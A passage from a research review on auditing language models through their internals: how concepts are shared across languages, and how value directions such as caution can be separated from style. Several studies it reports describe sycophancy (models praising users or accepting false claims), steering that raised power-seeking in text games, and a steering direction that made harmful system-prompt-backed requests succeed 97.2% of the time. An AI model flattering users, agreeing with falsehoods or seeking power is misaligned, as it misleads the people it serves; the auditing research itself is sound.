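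Copying all the activations from English to Chinese preserved just 27% to 50% of the likely next words. This doesn't show that the languages share little, because the copied activations may also make the model continue in English, which the measure counts as a failure. The ranking of models also suggests that the score is a poor measure of shared meaning, since GPT-2 XL, an old and mostly English model, scored highest for this pair and Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest.

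Grammar gives a clearer picture of when sharing occurs. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026), the researchers studied how models from five families make verbs agree with their subjects in 29 languages. They ran a prompt with one subject, such as "I", and replaced the output of a single attention head (one of the components that carry information between words) with its output for another subject, such as "she". Then they measured how far the model moved towards the verb form for "she":

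recovery = (preference after the swap − preference before it) / (preference when the subject really is "she" − preference before the swap)

A recovery of 1 means that one head restored the whole preference. Largely the same heads mattered across the 24 languages whose verbs clearly change with the subject. They mattered less in languages such as Chinese, whose verbs don't change. English fell in between, and was most like the 24 languages in the third person, where "I walk" becomes "she walks".

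So a model shares machinery between languages most where they require the same operation. This may extend to politeness. Hindi and Russian both make speakers choose between familiar and formal words for "you", and English doesn't, so a model might share more of its handling of courtesy between Hindi and Russian than between either and English. Nobody in these studies tested that. Gidi and colleagues warn that findings and interventions developed in one language may fail in another where the machinery differs, so auditors have good reason to study a model's internals in other languages as well as English.

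### How much stays specific to a language

Several of these studies describe the middle layers as neutral between languages. But Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, conclude that these features are represented everywhere in the model. They took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament in Spanish, Portuguese and French versions, and averaged the activations of Llama 3.2 1B over each sentence. In the first, middle and last layers, at least 98% of the sentences were closer to the average for their own language than to that for either of the others.

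They also trained a simple classifier to recognise about 200 languages from the activations. It scored between 0.88 and 0.91 in every layer, where 1 is perfect. Some sentences, such as *Este documento será publicado esta semana* ("This document will be published this week"), are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese. From the fourth layer on, the model tended to place them closer to Spanish than to Portuguese.

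Martins and Dunn accept that a model may also have concepts independent of language. If an activation is the sum of a concept part and a language part, a classifier can identify the language in every layer even if the concept part is the same across languages. A model also has to retain information about the language in order to reply in it. The study, which covers one very small model, is therefore evidence against the idea that the middle layers discard the language, but not against shared concepts.

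A more serious challenge comes from Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, who found that sharing between English and Mandarin depends heavily on the model. They grouped similar activations into clusters, treated each cluster as a concept, and calculated how much of each sentence fell into each concept. For a sentence and its translation, they then added up the smaller of the two shares for every concept:

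overlap = Σ min(English share, Mandarin share)

If an English sentence is 60% about money and 40% about dogs, and its translation is 50% about money, 20% about dogs and 30% about something else, the overlap is 0.5 + 0.2, or 0.7. To see how much unrelated sentences overlap, the researchers shuffled the Mandarin sentences and measured again. The table gives averages over all layers.

| Model | True translations | Shuffled sentences | Difference |
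|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.039 |

GPT-2's result is not surprising, because it learned mostly from English. The small differences in the other models are more striking, because most of the overlap between a sentence and its translation also appears between unrelated sentences. Sharing didn't increase with model size among the Qwen models.

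But the averages understate the sharing in some layers. In its best layer, Llama's difference was 0.098, almost the same as the 0.101 for Qwen3 8B, so the two models may differ more in how many layers share concepts than in whether any do. The method also left more than half of the text in a typical layer outside any cluster. Specht and colleagues note that shared punctuation and sentence structure may explain some of the remaining overlap.

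In the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found neurons for "hot" and "cold" that work across languages. Both results can be true, since a model may share its concepts for common adjectives across languages but much less of what it computes for an ordinary encyclopedia sentence. Advice to the dog-food seller is much more like an encyclopedia sentence than a single adjective. The evidence for sharing is therefore strongest for the simplest content, and an auditor can't assume that a finding about one model holds for another with different training data.

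### The same concept with a different weight

Even if a model has a single concept of honesty for all languages, an auditor can't conclude that it is equally honest in all of them. The concept affects an answer only through the steps that use it, and those steps can depend on the language.

Claude's "opposite of small" circuit is an example of the same features having different effects in different languages. The researchers singled out 27 features in the parts of the circuit that work across languages, and 20 of them were active for all three prompts. But only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams of all three. The shared features for "large" also pushed more strongly towards the English word than towards its French or Chinese equivalents, so the researchers describe English as the default output.

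The dog-food plan shows how this could change advice. Suppose a model represents two things in the same way in Hindi and Russian: how bad the seller's loss is, and how much she hopes for encouragement. Suppose also that its decision to warn her follows a simple rule:

log-odds of a warning = loss − *w* × hope

Let the loss be 2 and the hope be 1 in both languages. If *w* is 1 in Russian, the log-odds are 1 and the model warns her 73% of the time. If *w* is 3 in Hindi, the log-odds are −1 and it warns her 27% of the time. A researcher who compared only the Russian and Hindi representations would find them identical.

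These numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles the calibration drift that Li and colleagues found between English and Chinese. How readily the models assigned blame changed more between the two languages than their moral priorities did.

Factual recall is a useful parallel because facts have right answers. A model can answer a factual question correctly in English and get it wrong in another language. Dumas and colleagues describe a 2025 finding by Fierro and colleagues that multilingual models handle much of factual recall the same way regardless of language. In those tasks, unlike in translation, the model determined the content before the output language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar division in models trained on different mixtures of languages. The models used nearly identical representations across languages, with language-specific steps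 in the later layers. Models still tend to perform best in the language that dominates their training.

A model that shares a store of facts across languages can still give different answers in each. The Hindi name of a city might not retrieve the fact, or the model might retrieve it but fail to produce the right Hindi word. Anyone can catch a mistake about a capital city by looking up the answer. A lapse in honesty is harder to catch, because an auditor could mistake a softer warning in Hindi for politeness.

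Language could also affect a judgment before the last few layers. In Llama 2, the output language was in place before the concept, and in Llama 3.2 1B it was recognisable throughout. Every step that weighs the seller's loss against her hopes may therefore have access to the language she wrote in. This doesn't show that any step uses that information, but an auditor can't rule out that one does by finding a shared concept in the middle of the model.

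To measure the weight directly, an auditor could gradually strengthen the features for the loss and record the strength at which the advice changes from "launch" to "wait" in each language. Such a comparison may be possible, because in Anthropic's synonym swap the answer changed at about four times normal strength in all three languages. If the advice also changed at a similar strength in each language, that would be better evidence of equal weight than any amount of overlap. Testing honesty the same way would first require features that represent honesty itself, not just an honest tone.

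If the advice does differ, patching could help locate the cause. Suppose the model's advice is "wait" in Russian and "launch" in Hindi. The auditor could copy only the directions that encode the judgment of the plan from a middle layer of the Russian run into the Hindi one, without changing the language. If the Hindi advice changes to "wait", the two runs had already diverged by that layer. If it stays at "launch", later steps may be overriding the judgment, or the auditor may have copied the wrong directions. To help distinguish these two explanations, the auditor could copy the same directions between two Hindi runs, one about a profitable plan and one about a plan that loses money. If the advice still doesn't change, the directions probably don't encode the judgment.

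## Whether values and style can be told apart inside a model

Before an auditor can copy a judgment from a Russian conversation into a Hindi one, they have to find the activations that encode it. Researchers usually look for a *direction*, a pattern of change across many activations that correlates with a value such as caution. If the same direction affected a model's choices in both brisk and consoling conversations, that would be evidence that the same value guides the model in both styles. But texts that express different values usually differ in wording too, so a direction that seems to represent a value may partly represent a style.

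### How to find a value direction

To find a direction for caution, an auditor collects texts that express caution and texts that don't, runs the model on both, and subtracts the averages:

*v* = average activation on cautious texts − average activation on the other texts

Suppose a model had only two activations, one that tracked caution and one that tracked formality. If cautious replies average (3, 1) and reckless ones average (1, 1), subtracting the averages gives the direction (2, 0), which tracks only caution. But if the cautious replies were also more formal and averaged (3, 4), the direction would be (2, 3), which contains more formality than caution.

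The auditor scores a new reply by multiplying its activations by the matching numbers in the direction and adding the results. With the mixed direction (2, 3), a casual, cautious reply at (3, 1) scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 3, or 9. A formal, reckless reply at (1, 4) scores 1 × 2 + 4 × 3, or 14, so it looks more cautious just because it is formal. Real models have thousands of activations and rarely devote one to a single trait, so nobody would notice this mixture by looking at the numbers.

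An auditor who has also found a style direction, *s*, can subtract the overlap:

*v* without style = *v* − (*v* · *s* / *s* · *s*) × *s*

The dot means the same multiplying and adding. If formal and casual replies that are equally cautious give *s* = (0, 3), both products are 9, and the result is (2, 3) − (0, 3), or (2, 0). But if the formal examples were slightly more cautious than the casual ones, the subtraction would also remove some caution.

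Researchers check that a model uses a direction by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

new activation = old activation + *α* × *v*

If the model's advice to the dog-food seller changes from "launch" to "wait", the direction can affect its advice. The auditor also has to try random directions, because any disturbance may change an answer. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a direction for moral reasoning shifted the log-odds between two answers by 1.72 on average, while two random directions of the same strength shifted them by 0.78 and 0.64. Steering can also make replies less coherent. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a coherence score of 49.3 for steered replies and about 88 for prompted ones.

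### Value directions that work in several languages

In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for directions for 12 values that the Chinese state promotes, including integrity, friendliness, patriotism and the rule of law. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 write dilemmas on topics from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Each dilemma had one option that upheld a value and another that put short-term or personal gain first. Reviewers kept 14,400 dilemmas, which the team translated into English, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Arabic.

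Directions learned from the Chinese dilemmas raised agreement with the value-upholding options in all five other languages. This suggests that models represent these values in partly the same way across languages. Steering raised agreement by an average of 5.87 points across four models in the four languages with full results. The average falls to 4.0 without Mistral 7B in Chinese (19.85 points) and Llama 3.1 8B in Russian (18.12). Qwen2.5 32B, the largest model, gained only 1.26 points.

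A model can agree with an option without reliably choosing it. Before steering, Qwen3 8B rated the value-upholding options 89 on average in Chinese but chose them with a probability of only 63%. Steering raised this probability by 5.6 percentage points in Chinese and by 7.3 to 9.3 points in English, Japanese and Russian, so it affected choices as well as ratings.

It is less clear what the directions represent. The rejected option was selfish in every dilemma, and DeepSeek wrote both options, so a direction for integrity might represent good conduct in general, or the phrases DeepSeek uses to describe it. To rule this out, an auditor could steer towards integrity and check that choices about patriotism stay the same.

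A model can also express a value by default or because a system prompt tells it to. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for both in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, using 26,334 opening questions from real chatbot conversations. Models answered with no system prompt, and again with one that told them to prioritise a value, such as achievement or security. GPT-4o mini sorted each set of answers by whether they expressed the value. The researchers then calculated an *intrinsic* direction from the unprompted answers and a *prompted* direction from the prompted ones.

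The table shows how much steering raised Qwen2.5 7B's scores, averaged over ten values and five languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean). All the steering directions came from English text.

| Direction | Questionnaire, 6-point scale | Free-form answers, scored 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, minus its overlap with prompted | +0.47 | +0.48 |
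| Prompted, minus its overlap with intrinsic | +1.62 | +0.52 |

The English directions worked in the other four languages, and the two kinds of direction partly overlapped. The intrinsic direction moved the questionnaire scores by about a third of their range but the free-form scores by only a tenth, so an auditor who relied on the questionnaire could greatly overestimate how much the model's free-form answers had changed.

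The part of the achievement direction found only with prompts produced replies full of words such as "achieve", "excellence" and "goal". The prompt-only parts also promoted translations of such words. A direction can therefore seem to carry a value from English into Korean when it mainly adds Korean words for that value.

The prompted directions also shared a component that wasn't specific to any one value. Han and colleagues isolated it by subtracting each intrinsic direction from the matching prompted one and averaging the results. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B with this average, harmful requests backed by a system prompt succeeded 97.2% of the time on one test, up from 13.3%. An auditor who looks for a caution direction by telling a model to be cautious may therefore find one that partly represents obedience.

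In MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games, steering towards power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, while steering towards benevolence reduced both. This is better evidence that these directions affect more than vocabulary, because they changed choices in text very different from the ordinary chat replies they came from.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) also compared different kinds of text in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They studied 14 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They found directions for five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) using about 200 short scenarios per concern, then used those directions to score Reddit posts that people had already labelled.

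In all seven models that had not been fine-tuned for chat, each direction distinguished posts about its concern from comparison posts better than chance. In the weakest results, the post about the concern scored higher just over 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers also used the layer with the clearest separation, which makes a positive result more likely.

Steering had a more regular effect. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, scores on a moral questionnaire rose almost in a straight line as the researchers added more of the direction. The directions also shifted answers to a separate values questionnaire and to a question about political ideology. But these results all come from questionnaires, so they don't show whether a model steered towards care would advise the dog-food seller differently.

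### How values and style get mixed

People easily distinguish the morality of an action from the grammar of the sentence describing it, but some models conflate the two. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) described 17 actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medication, and wrote each description in four versions with different numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, while the correlation was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B's ratings and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B's. Qwen gave a grammatically flawless sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop a grammar rating of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10.

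Bad grammar hardly affected the models' moral ratings, but moral content did affect their grammar ratings. This is a problem for an auditor who uses such a model to grade style, because what a reply recommends could change its score for how well it is written. GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite kept grammar and morality largely separate.

A second set of sentences placed an object, such as a $25 or $7,500 watch, in the background of each action. This time, GPT-5.4 nano's ratings of economic value also rose with the morality of the action, with a correlation of 0.46. But the instructions appear to have asked about the economic value of the whole sentence, and someone could reasonably think that donating a kidney is worth more than a watch. The researchers compared the ratings with shop prices, not with people's answers to the same question.

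The evidence from inside the model is harder to dismiss. When Cho and colleagues reversed the moral direction in Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the model's economic ratings and shop prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 in the best layer. Moral information had apparently been interfering with the ratings. They reversed the direction because removing it didn't work reliably.

Steering a model's behaviour can also change its style. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B towards or away from 11 behaviours and views, such as seeking wealth or preferring an immediate reward to a larger one later. A model grader compared the steered and unsteered answers on 15 features, including formality, emotional tone and evaluative language. The difference was statistically significant in 424 of 495 tests. So if a steered model sounds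 more cautious, the auditor can't assume its decisions have changed as much as its tone.

The reverse can happen too. In *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*, Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025) steered Qwen1.5 14B to write like Shakespeare or like the classic Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. Some of the model's attention heads responded to both style and truth, and the two directions overlapped more in those heads than elsewhere. They removed the overlap, much as in the formula above, then steered along both directions. In the Chinese style, 50.0% of answers were truthful and informative, compared with 31.9% without this step. In the Shakespearean style, 38.9% were, compared with 33.3% for the best competing method.

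These figures don't show how much the styles reduce truthfulness, because the comparison leaves out the unsteered model. The method also pushes answers towards the truth, so it could be offsetting the damage from style rather than preventing it. The percentages for the competing methods are all consistent with a test of 72 questions. If that was the test's size, the lead in the Shakespearean style is four answers.

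Another approach is to train a separate network to split a text's representation into content and style. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) tried this with 20,000 news headlines. For each, Llama 3.1 8B wrote one headline with the same content in a different style and another in the same style about a different subject. The network learned to keep the content part similar across the first pair and the style part similar across the second, while still being able to rebuild the original representation.

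The style part captured mostly grammatical structure. When the researchers combined a headline about a court ruling on electoral districts with the style of one about the Dutch prime minister, they got "'Nodes' NYC courting's become last of state district judges". Much of this failure comes from the training examples, because the researchers had told Llama to preserve grammatical structure whenever it preserved style. Similarly, if every warm reply in an auditor's examples opened with a compliment, the auditor might find a direction for opening compliments and call it warmth.

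The method worked better on simple, artificial reviews of food and drink. A classifier given only the style part could tell food from drink just 52% of the time, which is close to guessing. Two existing representations of style contained far more content, and classifiers given those identified the subject 96% and 97% of the time.

Wibisono and Wang again had some trouble with more varied restaurant reviews. When they rewrote a complaint about oversalted chicken in 100 other styles, an automatic scorer rated the rewrites as positive on average. If restyling changed advice about a business plan in the same way, an auditor would have to record a change of verdict.

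### A test for both value and style

For the dog-food case, an auditor could look for a direction that represents caution with the seller's savings. The model would again choose between "pay" and "hold" for the supplier's deposit. The test has four steps:

1. **Find the value direction in one register.** The auditor collects brisk English replies that match in tone and length but differ in how well they protect her savings. The auditor also chooses the layer and steering strength using brisk conversations only.
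2. **Predict choices in other registers.** The auditor scores the model's activations just before it chooses, in consoling English and in Hindi and Russian. The score should predict "hold" even among plans with similar figures, and do so better than a program that only counts words.
3. **Change those choices.** Suppose the model normally pays once the plan makes $2 per customer, and steering towards caution raises that threshold to $10 in brisk conversations. It should rise by a similar amount in consoling ones, while random directions should have much less effect.
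4. **Change the style alone.** The auditor finds a second direction from consoling and brisk replies that make the same recommendation. Adding it should make readers rate the messages as warmer, but the threshold should stay within a small margin, such as $1.

The auditor could vary style more widely by borrowing from the 1,010 writing instructions that Kim and Jurgens (2026) collected for *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*. "Sound friendly and open" would be suitable, but "Use euphemism for delicate topics" would not, because a euphemism could hide the loss.

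The best evidence on the fourth step comes from research on flattery. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) distinguished praising a user ("You are brilliant") from accepting a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5. They used only questions the model answered correctly when asked neutrally. In Qwen3 30B, the directions for praise and false agreement were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.2, where 1 means identical. Steering the model towards praise made it flatter users more but barely changed how often it accepted false claims, and steering it towards false agreement barely changed its praise.

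This comes close to changing the manner without changing the answer. But the model could already do the subtraction correctly, and being kind is no reason to answer 5. Praise may be harder to separate from a verdict on a business plan.

Steering had changed the model's style, so Adarsh and colleagues tried to undo those changes by adding a second direction for a feature such as formality or evaluative language. This reversed about 78% of the changes, and the model still preferred the same option about 93% of the time. However, they had selected answers whose style score had jumped from one extreme to the other, so some scores might have moved back anyway because of noise in the grading. They also counted a preference as unchanged unless it reversed, so they could have missed preferences that became much weaker.

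The effect of steering along a direction can also depend on register. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with false claims 93% of the time under a casual framing, 5% under a neutral one and 2% under an expert one. The researchers used casual prompts to find a direction for reducing sycophancy. On hard factual questions, steering with it reduced agreement with correct claims by 3% under the casual framing and by 30% under the neutral one. An auditor who tested only casual prompts would have missed most of this side effect.

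The table shows how far these studies go towards the full test.

| Part of the test | Closest evidence | Models | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting choices in another register | Yu and colleagues | 14 models, 7 to 70 billion parameters | The directions predicted people's labels for posts, not the models' own choices |
| Changing choices in another language | Xu and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | A check that each direction affects only its own value |
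| Changing choices in another kind of text | Han and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | The games differ from chat in much more than register |
| Changing style but not choices | Vennemeyer and colleagues | Qwen3 30B and 4B, Llama 3.1 8B | Questions that require judgment |
| Changing style but not choices | Adarsh and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B | A measure of how much each preference weakened |

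None of these studies takes a value direction from one register, uses it to predict and change choices in another, and then tests a style direction on the same choices. The models they studied are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Outside auditors could run the full test on open models, but they would need the developer's help to run it on Claude or GPT because they can't read or change those models' activations.

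If the caution direction failed in consoling conversations, the model might represent caution differently there, or the original direction might have partly captured briskness. The auditor could find a second caution direction using only consoling conversations, then test both directions in both registers. If the new direction worked in both, the original had probably picked up briskness from the brisk examples used to find it. If each direction worked only in its own register, the model would probably lack the uniformity that Herrmann and Levinstein look for, and the auditor would have to test its caution separately in each register.
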